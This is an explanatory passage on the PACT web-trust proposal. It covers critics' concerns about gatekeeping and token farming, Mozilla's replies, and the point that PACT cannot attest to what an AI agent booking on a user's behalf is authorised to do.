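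The blog post *The Open Web Doesn't Need Another Trust Oligopoly* (2026), on rud.is, lists legitimate visitors that have no relationship with an issuer, including web archives, security researchers, news-feed readers, Tor users and less common browsers. It also predicts that people will farm tokens and sell them. If Anchors respond by demanding proof of approved hardware, PACT would bring back what critics disliked about Web Environment Integrity.

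Mozilla replies that each website chooses its Moderator and each Moderator chooses its Anchors, so a new Anchor doesn't need a dominant company's permission. It concedes that this can't reverse existing concentration, and that Moderators with poor information about Anchors would probably stick to well-known ones, which could create new gatekeepers. Openness therefore depends on the aggregate scores, the least detailed part of the design. Cloudflare says that people anywhere must be able to build their own device or browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web, and that "we should stop" if that property cannot hold (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans*, 2026).

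Mozilla argues that PACT leaves nobody worse off than today, since people without an Endorsement can still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account. But now that bots solve CAPTCHAs better than people do, a website that trusts its Anchors may give little or no access to visitors who solve one.

Search Engine Journal also objects that PACT can show that a person is behind a request but not what an agent is allowed to do. Letting an agent's operator run its own Anchor, as Mozilla suggests, doesn't change this, so the booking company would still need a signed attestation of what Dana approved.

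A small platform could get that attestation accepted by starting with low stakes. The booking company could allow it five open bookings without a deposit, which risks at most 275 euros, and raise the limit as patients turn up. People who have no account with any platform need a way to book without an agent. A physiotherapy clinic can provide this simply by continuing to answer the phone.
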